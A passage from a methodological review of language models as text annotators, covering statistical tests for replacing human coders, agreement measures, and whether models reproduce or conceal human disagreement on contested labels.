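The sample made this comparison harder for the models because half of the 20 texts were those that had divided them most. When models split evenly on a text, any human label matches only half of them. This probably explains why the five specialists who labelled texts on climate security and fiscal policy agreed with the models 90% of the time on texts the models agreed on, but 56% of the time on texts that divided them. The specialists' agreement with the crowd workers was similar on both sets of texts, at 68% and 66% respectively.

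### A study in which models did poorly

Camporese and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. Their texts were 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether they had found a security flaw in a piece of source code. Four people had each labelled a quarter of the comments for nine codes, and each had then reviewed another person's labels. The researchers obtained the labels before publication, so that no model could have learned them in training. For each annotator in turn, they removed that person's labels and had a model fill them in.

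They tried four prompts, each with more help than the last. The first contained only the names of the codes, and average kappa across the four models was 0.37. Adding definitions and examples raised it to 0.42. Adding other people's labels on other comments lowered it to 0.35, and adding pairs of similar comments with opposite labels, plus an explanation of each difference, brought it back to 0.42. With this fullest prompt, GPT-5 averaged 0.26, Claude 4 0.30, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.53 and Qwen3-Max 0.61. The codes varied a great deal:

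| Kappa with the fullest prompt | GPT-5 | Claude 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student found no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Variable or method names mentioned | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Line numbers mentioned | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Camporese and colleagues compare these values with a human kappa of 0.97 and conclude that models cannot reliably replace a human annotator on such material. The comparison is unfair because the 0.97 measures agreement between an annotator and a reviewer who could see the annotator's labels, and people who check a label tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong. Two people who labelled the comments separately would almost certainly have agreed less. Without two independent sets of human labels, there is no way to tell whether Qwen3-Max's 0.61 is worse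 than a person would have scored.

Poor reading may not explain all of the low scores. The models filled in whole spreadsheets through chat interfaces, and the researchers dropped other models that returned the wrong number of rows. With one prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as containing variable names, which looks more like a failure to do the task than a different definition of "variable name".

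The codebook may also have contributed, because its example of a comment that mentions line numbers begins "In this line" and contains no number. An annotator who takes the code's name literally would reject that example.

Still, GPT-5 and Claude 4 did so badly on several codes that a stricter human baseline would hardly change the result. Both models are now more than a year old, so the study is less useful as evidence of what current models can do than as evidence that agreement has to be checked for each task, model and code.

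### Holding out one annotator at a time

None of these comparisons fixed in advance how far a model could fall short of people before it counted as a poor substitute. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that does. It needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 texts. For categorical labels it works like this:

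1. Hold out one annotator, $j$.
2. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as annotator $j$.
3. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of texts on which the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which the annotator's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
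4. Test whether the model falls short of the annotator by less than a margin $\varepsilon$, which stands for the money and effort that the model saves.
5. Repeat for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and pass the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The null hypothesis in the fourth step is that the model is too much worse:

$$H_{0j}: \rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

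Suppose that, over 100 texts, the model matches the remaining annotators better than annotator $j$ on 12, worse on 10 and equally well on 78. Then $\rho_j^f = 0.90$ and $\rho_j^h = 0.88$. In a paired t-test, the model beats this annotator with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.006) but not with no margin (p ≈ 0.34). The result can therefore depend on the margin, which is how much agreement the researcher is willing to give up for a cheaper annotator.

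Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This count is generous because up to 24 combinations were tried on each dataset. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open models such as Llama 3.1.

Hoyle and colleagues used the test in ProxAnn, where people and language models judged how well documents fitted the theme of a group. They concluded that the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This is a slight overstatement because the test is one-sided. A pass shows only that a model isn't worse than people by more than the margin, so a model that agrees with people far better than they agree with each other also passes.

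### Swapping one label in a panel

The first test needs enough labels from each person for a separate comparison. Crowdsourced datasets often can't supply them, because each worker labels only a few texts. Omar and colleagues, a team that includes all three designers of the first test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets were unsuitable for it. Their AltRA-Test ignores who gave which label:

1. Draw a random sample of texts with replacement, as in an ordinary bootstrap.
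2. For each text, draw $k$ of its human labels at random, usually three.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one random label per text with the model's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, $R_h$, and for the mixed panel, $R_m$.
5. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$ is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The null hypothesis is that the swap costs more agreement than the margin allows:

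$$H_0: R_m + \varepsilon \le R_h, \qquad \varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

Here $c$ is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, and $k_c$ is the panel size used to calibrate it. Omar and colleagues recommend $c = 0.1$ and $k_c = 3$. With three labels per text, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%, so the margin is 0.02 if the human alpha is 0.80 and 0.06 if it is 0.40. They chose 0.1 from simulations with known correct labels. With 200 texts, the test passed 98% of simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

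The formula also gives a rough standard for model-human agreement, $R_{mh}$. In a panel of $k$ labels, a share $2/k$ of the pairs includes the model, so if the labels occur at similar rates,

$$R_m - R_h \approx \frac{2}{k}\,(R_{mh} - R_h)$$

With the recommended settings, the model stays within the margin when

$$R_{mh} > R_h - 0.15\,(1 - R_h)$$

For Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable concepts, where the human alpha was 0.61, this shortcut gives a threshold of 0.55, which the models near 0.64 exceed but those near 0.47 don't. For the less reliable concepts the threshold is only 0.17, and every model except perhaps Mistral-7B easily exceeds it. GPT-4o exceeds the threshold of 0.69 for news topics. LLooM's model falls below the threshold of 0.59 for "Social Justice Focus" with both annotators. The shortcut leaves out sampling error, which the full test includes, so a model that barely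 exceeds the threshold could still fail the full test.

### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues ran the full test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They tested each model only on the datasets it could process, which gave 201 model-dataset pairs. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, the models passed in 95 (47%). The second figure overstates the models' performance, because the researchers used the same data to choose the prompt and to run the test.

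Agreement depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. The table gives results with the reasoning prompt for CEBaB and three of those four.

| Dataset | Alpha, human panel | Alpha, mixed panel | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |
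| Flickr8k (image captions) | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | None |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |

On CEBaB, replacing a person with any of the models made the panel more consistent. By the approximation above, the best models had an alpha of about 0.83 with the human annotators, who had an alpha of 0.72 with one another. On Flickr8k, the best model lowered the panel's alpha by 0.02 and failed because the margin there is 0.013. The most striking failure was on "Loneliness", where ambiguity can't explain why the models did so badly, because people agreed almost perfectly.

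The overall pass rates also combine results from very different models. Eleven of the 18 are open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Counting the best prompt for each pair of model and dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 of 20, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. The three Gemini models and two GPT-5.6 models together passed in 61 of their 94 pairs (65%), compared with 34 of 107 (32%) for all the other models.

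Passing the test means little when human annotators barely agree, because the test's margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, even a model that labelled at random sometimes passed once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets, which make up 39 of the 201 pairs, fall well below that, as does "emotive rhetoric", with a human alpha of −0.02. A team working on that concept would have to revise the codebook before it could learn anything from testing whether a model could replace human annotators.

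For one image dataset, Omar and colleagues could compare the verdicts with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most concept names have no known correct answers, and without them the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

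The test also compares the model with a typical annotator from the whole group, who may not represent everyone in it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels drew on all annotators. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3-12B passed in all 13, and the other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

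## Whether models disagree on the same texts as people

An overall alpha between a model and a person doesn't show whether they disagree about texts that also divide people or about texts that no careful reader would hesitate over. Researchers who write that language models reproduce human disagreement can mean any of three things, and each needs different data.

The claim that models disagree on the same texts as people can mean that a model disagrees with people more often on texts that people disagree about than on texts they agree about. Testing this requires at least three human labels per text, two to show whether people disagree and a third to compare with the model's label.

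They can also mean that different models give contested texts different labels. To test this, researchers need several models that can all do the task, because a model that can't will disagree with the others on uncontested texts too.

In the strictest sense, models disagree on the same texts as people when a single model's probabilities match the proportions of human labels. If 60% of people would call a post advocacy, the model should give "advocacy" a probability of about 0.6. A few labels per text are barely enough to check this. Even if 60% of all annotators would say yes, exactly three members of a random panel of five will say yes only about 35% of the time.

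Most recent models disagree more with people and with one another on texts that people disagree about, at least for the political concepts researchers have tested this way. The evidence that model probabilities match the proportion of people who choose each label is much weaker, and it varies with the model and the concept.

### Comparing models with a held-out coder

Nakamura and colleagues set aside the labels of one of their three coders. They called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and contested if they didn't, then checked how often each model matched the third coder. They repeated this for each coder and averaged the results over the 13 models.

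| Agreement with the held-out coder | Clear texts | Contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts with human alpha above 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven concepts with human alpha below 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When two of three coders disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third coder's label is always the majority label. The right-hand column therefore shows that the models matched the majority label on about two thirds of contested texts. A model that copied one of the three coders at random would match it equally often.

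The figures for clear texts include cases in which the held-out coder disagreed with both of the others. Pooling the studies and removing these cases gives agreement of roughly 0.93 for the more reliable concepts and 0.90 for the less reliable ones, so the models did nearly as well on both groups when all three coders agreed. Most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.81 comes from the removed cases, which were more common in the less reliable group.

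Lower agreement on contested texts than on unanimous ones doesn't prove that contested texts are harder for the model. Suppose three coders label 100 texts for a rare concept. They all say no to 80 and all say yes to 5, while 10 texts get one yes and 5 get two. An annotator who answered no every time, without reading the texts, would match the coders on 94% of the unanimous texts and the majority on 67% of the contested ones. The recent models' alphas with the coders are too high for the models to be doing this, but a team with a rare concept should check how often its model answers yes before concluding that contested texts are harder for it.

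### How often the models split

Comparing models with one another avoids this problem, since models that always said no would never split. To measure how divided the 13 models were on a text, Nakamura and colleagues used Gini impurity. If $p$ is the share of models that say yes,

$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

The models' disagreement on a text is the probability that two models picked at random from the panel give it different labels, where the same model can be picked twice. It is 0 when all 13 models agree, 0.14 when one differs from the rest, 0.26 when two do, and almost 0.50 when they split seven to six.

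| Mean Gini impurity across 13 models | Coders unanimous | Coders split | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alpha above 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.120 to 0.229 |
| Human alpha below 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.091 to 0.217 |

Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on the texts that split the coders, which is good evidence that people and models have trouble with many of the same texts. Still, the models were on average far from evenly divided on these texts. Their average Gini impurity was 0.25, close to the value for 11 models against two, although a mixture of unanimous and evenly split texts could also produce it. Three coders who split two to one have a Gini impurity of 0.44. Part of the difference is due to selection, because these texts were selected for splitting the coders. But it does mean that a panel of models can agree about a text that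 divides people.

The codebooks that GPT-5.5 drafted don't explain the pattern. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the test on two manifesto studies, using the original researchers' instructions and the original coders' labels. For nostalgia, Gini impurity was 0.163 where the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they didn't. For economic and social policy, which has three categories, the figures were 0.276 and 0.364, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

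The crowd workers in the same project were also more divided on the texts that split the models. Their disagreement, measured by average Gini impurity, was 14 percentage points higher on the ten texts per concept that the models disputed most than on the ten they disputed least. But this didn't hold for every concept. On the texts about climate security and fiscal policy, the workers agreed with one another 60% of the time where the models agreed and 66% of the time where the models split. The workers may have found the whole task hard, which would leave no easy texts for them to agree on.

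*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested six models from different companies on transcripts of maths tutoring, with 30 possible labels for each tutor remark. Accuracy fell as the models disagreed more. The paper measured accuracy against labels that two experts had settled by discussion, so the result shows that disagreement between models signals likely errors, but not that the experts initially disagreed about the same remarks. Labels also varied more between companies than between models from one company or between personas given to a model, so a panel from a single company might miss some of the texts that a more varied panel would disagree on.

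### Varying the prompt and repeating the run

Many projects use only one model, so Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether a single model's labels change more on contested texts. They built 64 prompts by including or omitting each of six parts, such as the classification rules and the instruction to reason step by step, and gave each prompt to seven open models. Separately, they ran one prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets a model's answers vary from run to run.

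The prompt columns below give Gini impurity across the 64 prompts for the seven more reliable concepts. The last two columns give the share of texts, from all 14 concepts, whose label changed at least once in ten runs.

| Model | Prompts, coders unanimous | Prompts, coders split | Runs, coders unanimous | Runs, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13.1% | 30.8% |
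| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 11.9% | 15.0% |

Changing the prompt helped identify the texts that coders disagreed on for six of the seven models, and the results for the less reliable concepts were similar. The exception was Mistral-7B. Its labels depended heavily on the prompt even when all three coders agreed, so its instability is of little use for identifying such texts.

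Repeating the run was much less informative. The difference between unanimous and contested texts was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Even for Qwen2.5-14B, 94% of the contested texts got the same label ten times in a row. The signal was clearest for GPT-OSS-20B. If its rates apply to all 1,400 texts, about 59% of the texts whose labels changed were contested, compared with 28% of all texts.

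These seven are small open models from 2025 or earlier, and Nakamura and colleagues didn't run either test on the larger commercial models. A team that wants to use repeated runs to find contested texts would have to try the method on its own model first.

### Ritual singing, where people agree and models don't

Models can also disagree with each other on texts that people find easy. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two people had independently decided whether each description mentioned each of six kinds of synchronized behaviour. The table compares the two people's kappa with the kappas of all 21 pairs of models.

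| Concept | Two humans | Average pair of models | Best pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous singing | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Synchronous dancing | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Synchronous praying | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Synchronous chanting | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Synchronous marching | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Other synchronous movement | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The gap for singing is very large, but two unsuitable models lower the averages. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, marked nearly every behaviour as present in nearly every ritual, so its kappa with every other model was close to zero. Perplexity Sonar labelled different material, because it received the name of the ritual, the culture and the details of the source instead of the descriptions, and had to search the web for the answer.

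Without the two unsuitable models, the average kappa between models rises from 0.23 to 0.42 over the six concepts, compared with 0.57 for the two humans. The models still agree less than people on singing, where people agreed almost perfectly. The remaining ten pairs of models would average only 0.57 there even if every pair that included an unsuitable model had the lowest kappa of any pair, and the best pair reached 0.71.

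The models seem to have had very different thresholds. When they judged one behaviour at a time, DeepSeek V3.1 found on average only 26% of the cases that the human coders had settled on, while Llama 3.2 found 99%. The definition of synchronous singing requires people to sing "the same melody and rhythm in unison", which a description of a ritual may not state. An annotator who reads that "the women sang as they walked" (an invented example) has to decide whether that counts. The human coders may have shared an assumption about such cases that wasn't in the definition. The length of the descriptions may also have contributed. Half had more than 650 words, and in a larger set of 115 ritual features, models were more likely to find things that weren't there when the text was long.

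For that larger set, Goodall and colleagues also had four models label the features ten times. When more than 90% of the runs gave the same label, that label matched the human one 81% of the time, compared with 68% when half of the runs or fewer agreed. The correlation between agreement across runs and matching the human label was strongest for GPT-OSS-120B (0.36) and absent for Llama 3.2. Most of the human labels came from one expert, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches were on texts that people would also label differently.

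### Matching the proportions of human labels

Suppose three of five people label a comment "annoyance" and two label it "amusement". A model that reproduced this disagreement would split its answers about the same way. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested four models on 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperatures, and treated the share of answers that included a category as the model's probability for that category.

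Their main measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of human labels, $Q$ the distribution of the model's answers and $M$ the average of the two,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. For the comment above, a model that always answered "annoyance" would have a divergence of 0.24, while one that answered "annoyance" 70% of the time and "amusement" the rest of the time would have a divergence below 0.01.

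Inoshita and colleagues also measured the uncertainty in each distribution by its entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same label and 1 for an even split between two labels. They then checked whether comments with high human entropy also had high model entropy.

| Model | Average divergence from human labels | Correlation of human and model entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
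| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this dataset | 0.299 | 0.47 |

The four prompted models were only slightly more uncertain about comments that divided people. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached a correlation of 0.47, about twice as high, after training on labels from the same dataset. Entropy estimates from three to five labels are noisy, which lowers every correlation in the table, but noise alone can't explain values near 0.2 because RoBERTa scored much higher despite it. *Beyond Consensus* describes methods that train a model to predict the whole distribution of labels for each text.

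Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on similar data, not a larger model. The claim about training data is plausible, but they didn't test any large models, so the experiment can't show that size doesn't help.

The paper's title also overstates how well the models capture the labels. On comments that all annotators labeled with the same emotion, the four models' average divergences ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. A model that gave one fixed answer per comment would have to mislabel 31% to 56% of these comments to score so badly. Much of the gap therefore comes from disagreement over which emotion a comment expresses, even when the annotators are unanimous.

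Models agreed with people more on some concepts than on others. Across comments, the share of people who chose "gratitude" correlated with the share of a model's answers that chose it at 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the model. For "approval", the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.15. Agreement was higher for emotions that people tend to express with characteristic words, such as "thanks", than for those that a reader has to infer from context. A score for how closely an emotion's name and vocabulary match the comments predicted these differences fairly well (a correlation of 0.51 across 28 categories).

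Researchers can adjust a model's probabilities with human labels. The most successful of three methods fitted a rising curve for each emotion to convert the model's share of answers into the expected human share. It reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. None of the adjusted models came close to RoBERTa.

Instead of sampling 40 answers to get probabilities from a model, Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked for the probabilities directly. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability to each category for 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five people as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion. For a collection of online comments, the models gave probabilities to "yes", "no" and "unclear" as answers to whether each comment was hate speech.

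The model's stated probabilities were closer to the human proportions than its top label alone. For the news sentences, average divergence was 0.13 to 0.16 with the probabilities and 0.26 to 0.30 with only the top label. For hate speech, it was 0.18 to 0.28 with the probabilities and 0.23 to 0.33 with only the top label. But hedging can lower divergence even if the model hedges in the same way on every text, because a wrong label with 80% of the probability adds less to the divergence than one with 100%.

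Wang and Li also checked whether, among sentences to which a model gave the same top label, a higher probability went with more human votes for that label. A model that hedged equally on every sentence would fail this test. Higher probabilities did go with more votes for "factual" and "writer's opinion" with all three models, but there was no such trend for "mixed". This may be because a sentence can fall under "mixed" for different reasons. A probability of 0.9 for "mixed" could mean that the model found both fact and opinion in the sentence, which doesn't show whether people would see the same balance.

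A further analysis grouped the texts by how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H(Q)}{\log K}$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $K$ the number of categories. With three categories, a model that is certain gets 1, one that gives each category a third gets 0, and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.42. Wang and Li then computed the human annotators' Krippendorff's alpha in each group. For the news sentences, human alpha rose steadily with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but the relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B. For hate speech, the most concentrated group had the highest human alpha with all three models, but the groups in between followed no consistent order.

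Even the clearest of these results shows only that people tend to agree more on news sentences that Luna and Sonnet 5 are more certain about. A probability of 0.6 may not mean that 60% of people would choose the label. Some of the pattern may also come from differences between the groups in how common each label is.

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) studied variation between model annotators in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and Li report that such studies find partial alignment with human disagreement and differences between models.

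### Separating model error from ambiguity in the task

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* proposes a way to estimate how much a model could still improve if some of its disagreement with people comes from contested texts. The method applies to labels that have an order, such as ratings from 1 to 4. It uses a set of reference labels, and two new people label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. Errors of one step count as boundary errors and larger ones as conceptual errors. Boundary errors resemble threshold differences, although a difference in criteria can also move a rating by one step.

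For each type of error, let $h$ be the people's error rate and $m$ the model's. The method divides the model's errors into a part due to the task and a part specific to the model:

$$\text{task} = \frac{hm}{h+m}, \qquad \text{model} = \frac{m^2}{h+m}$$

The paper applied this method to four educational tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four. Nearly all of the improvement was in the part of the error specific to the model, while the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. The paper presents this as support for the method.

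The formula produces much of that stability. If people make errors on 10% of texts and a model's error rate improves from 40% to 30%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8.0% to 7.5%, while the part attributed to the model falls from 32.0% to 22.5%. The method is also harsh on a model that does as well as people, because if both have an error rate of 20%, it attributes half of the model's errors to the model.

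A more basic problem is that the formula uses only error rates, so it gives the same result whether the model and the people erred on the same texts or on different ones. It would still attribute some of a model's errors to ambiguity even if the model failed only on texts that people found easy. The method also needs a correct reference label for every text, which a contested text may not have.

With several human labels per text, a researcher can instead count how many mismatches fall on texts that divided the coders. A rough calculation from Nakamura and colleagues' figures suggests that, for the more reliable concepts, the 19% of texts on which coders disagreed accounted for about 62% of the mismatches between models and individual coders. For the less reliable concepts, the 37% of texts on which coders disagreed accounted for about 73%. Many of these mismatches were unavoidable, because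 when three coders split two to one, any label contradicts at least one of them. The remaining mismatches, on texts where all three coders agreed, are the best place to look for model errors.

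## How language-model annotation can hide human disagreement

Suppose three people label each of 100 texts yes or no for "Advocacy". All three say yes to 30 texts and no to another 30. They split two to one on the other 40, with a yes majority on 20 and a no majority on 20. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees on each split text, so the average pair agrees on about 73 of the 100 texts. Half of the labels are yes, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.47.

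If a model gives every text the majority label, it matches each person on the 60 unanimous texts and, on average, on two thirds of the rest.

| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| The model and a person | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| The model and a second model like it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three people marked 30 texts as being about advocacy, and at least one person marked 70, so 40 texts are contested. The model marks 50, but its labels don't show which texts are contested, even though it agrees with people far better than they agree with one another. The two models agree perfectly, so a team that used only them would conclude that the name is clear.

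Using a single human annotator would also hide the contested texts, and so would publishing only majority votes. A team with three annotators has their individual labels before it merges them, but it never collects those labels if a model replaces the annotators.

The example is extreme. Most recent models are more divided on texts that people disagree about, at least for political concepts, but anyone who uses one model with one prompt won't see that division.

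### Why a replacement test accepts this model

This model would easily pass AltRA-Test, which replaces one human label per text with the model's and checks whether agreement drops. The replacement makes about 13 of the 40 split texts unanimous and raises the panel's alpha from 0.47 to about 0.65.

Omar and colleagues designed the test for projects that need one target label per text, where only what annotators agree on matters. They write that the test is "not sufficient" when the goal is to represent different perspectives. In one simulation, they split annotators into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

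A stricter version, EQ-AltRA-Test, proposed for projects that study disagreement, also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. The majority-label model would fail because it raises alpha by 0.18, more than the margin of about 0.05.

Real models can also raise the panel's agreement. With the step-by-step prompt, they did so in 49 of the 71 cases that passed the ordinary test, though not always by more than the margin. On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, every model raised alpha by at least 0.05. The margin there is about 0.03, so all of them would probably fail the stricter test.

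Alpha can also rise because a model avoids careless mistakes that people make, so a rise doesn't prove that a point of view has disappeared. For example, some of the disagreement about whether a restaurant review praises the service is probably due to carelessness. Finding out how much requires reading the texts people disagreed on.

### Accepting a bare name without question

Human coders in a pilot round often ask what a name should cover, and their questions force the researcher to decide. A model given the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no" will return a plausible label for every article. Halterman and Keith call this risk "silent failure". They add that label-only prompts limit the model's ability to report that the name is unclear.

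One of their examples is their own 2021 study of police inaction during communal violence in India, for which they and two colleagues asked a model "Did police fail to act or not intervene?" without defining intervention. If officers arrived after the violence had ended, or fired into the air and left (both hypothetical cases), either yes or no would seem reasonable. They also cite experiments on 25 social science benchmarks in which most prompts left out the category definitions.

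*CURE* restricts the model's answer even further by asking GPT-4o to name the main concept of a film review in a single word, such as "acting" or "plot". A review that devotes equal space to both has no single right answer, and the prompt gives GPT-4o no way to indicate this. GPT-4o then sorts the words into groups, and each review gets one group name as its concept.

Halterman and Keith support their argument with examples and don't measure how often human annotators would have asked for clarification. Crowd workers who label through a website often can't ask anyone either. But if several workers interpret a bare name differently, their labels will differ, and the low agreement may prompt someone to check the name. A single model produces only one set of labels, so there is no disagreement between annotators to prompt that check.

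### Definitions learned in training

Writing a definition into the prompt helps only if the model uses it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a short account of research at Caltech, gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It may be toxic in an online game, where it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group. A model trained on many discussions of toxicity may have learned a meaning that fits neither definition.

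Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on six datasets of toxic or hateful comments. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used sentence embeddings to measure how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models tended to label a dataset more accurately when their explanations were closer to its definition. The correlation was 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets, so closeness of definition accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Three measures of whether a model had memorized the texts showed no positive relationship with accuracy.

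The study also tested whether better prompts could correct a model's mistakes. Each model first labelled 1,000 texts per dataset, given only the task's name. Adding definitions, worked examples and automatically improved prompts then corrected only 34.8% of the errors. High-confidence errors were the hardest to correct.

Learned definitions don't necessarily cause the other 65%. The study counts a label as an error whenever it differs from the dataset's label, and on a contested text the dataset may record only one of two defensible answers. No prompt can reliably fix such an error. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

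Models do respond to the definitions they receive. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from another dataset, narrower definitions led to fewer toxic labels and broader ones to more. The meaning a model has already learned therefore limits how far a definition can move its labels, but doesn't fix them completely. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same whether or not the definition matched the dataset, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch.

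A model's learned idea of a concept can hide a gap in a codebook. Suppose a definition of toxicity doesn't specify whether insults between friends count. People who follow it will disagree about those insults, but a model that falls back on its own idea of toxicity will label them all the same way, so its labels won't reveal the gap. The Caltech researchers suggest that a model's idea may lean towards the majority interpretation. If so, the model will behave much like the one in the opening example.

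To test whether a definition affects a model's labels, a researcher can write two definitions that require opposite labels for some texts, such as one that counts insults between players and one that requires an attack on a protected group. If the model gives "you are awful at this" the same label under both, it is relying on something other than the definition.

### Agreement among models

Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they have all learned similar meanings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that language models used as judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, and that relying on them for contested tasks such as detecting hate speech risks losing what human disagreement could reveal.

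Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, measured agreement between models on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses labelled safe or unsafe. Five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, labelled the responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of these responses.

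Language models sometimes disagree with each other less than people do, but the experiment doesn't show this, because no group of people labelled the same responses. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models disagreed less than people on safety, and infer that human disagreement on BeaverTails is probably larger. They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset, but that range assumes people would disagree on 10% to 20% of responses, as the models did. That rate is also far from unanimity, and if half the responses were unsafe, it would give kappas between 0.6 and 0.8.

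Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community support in New York, using a codebook of 20 labels. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt independently. Against the workers' majority labels, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Against GPT-4's labels, Llama scored 0.62. The models' labels were therefore closer to each other than to the crowd's, and a researcher who checked one model against the other would have overestimated how well it matched the crowd.

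Repeated runs of a single model are even less informative about human disagreement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 24 emotional and related qualities in Polish texts, positive agreement was 0.925 between runs of DeepSeek-V3 and 0.791 between two people. If a team reported 0.925 as the reliability of its labels, readers would think the concept names were much clearer than they are.

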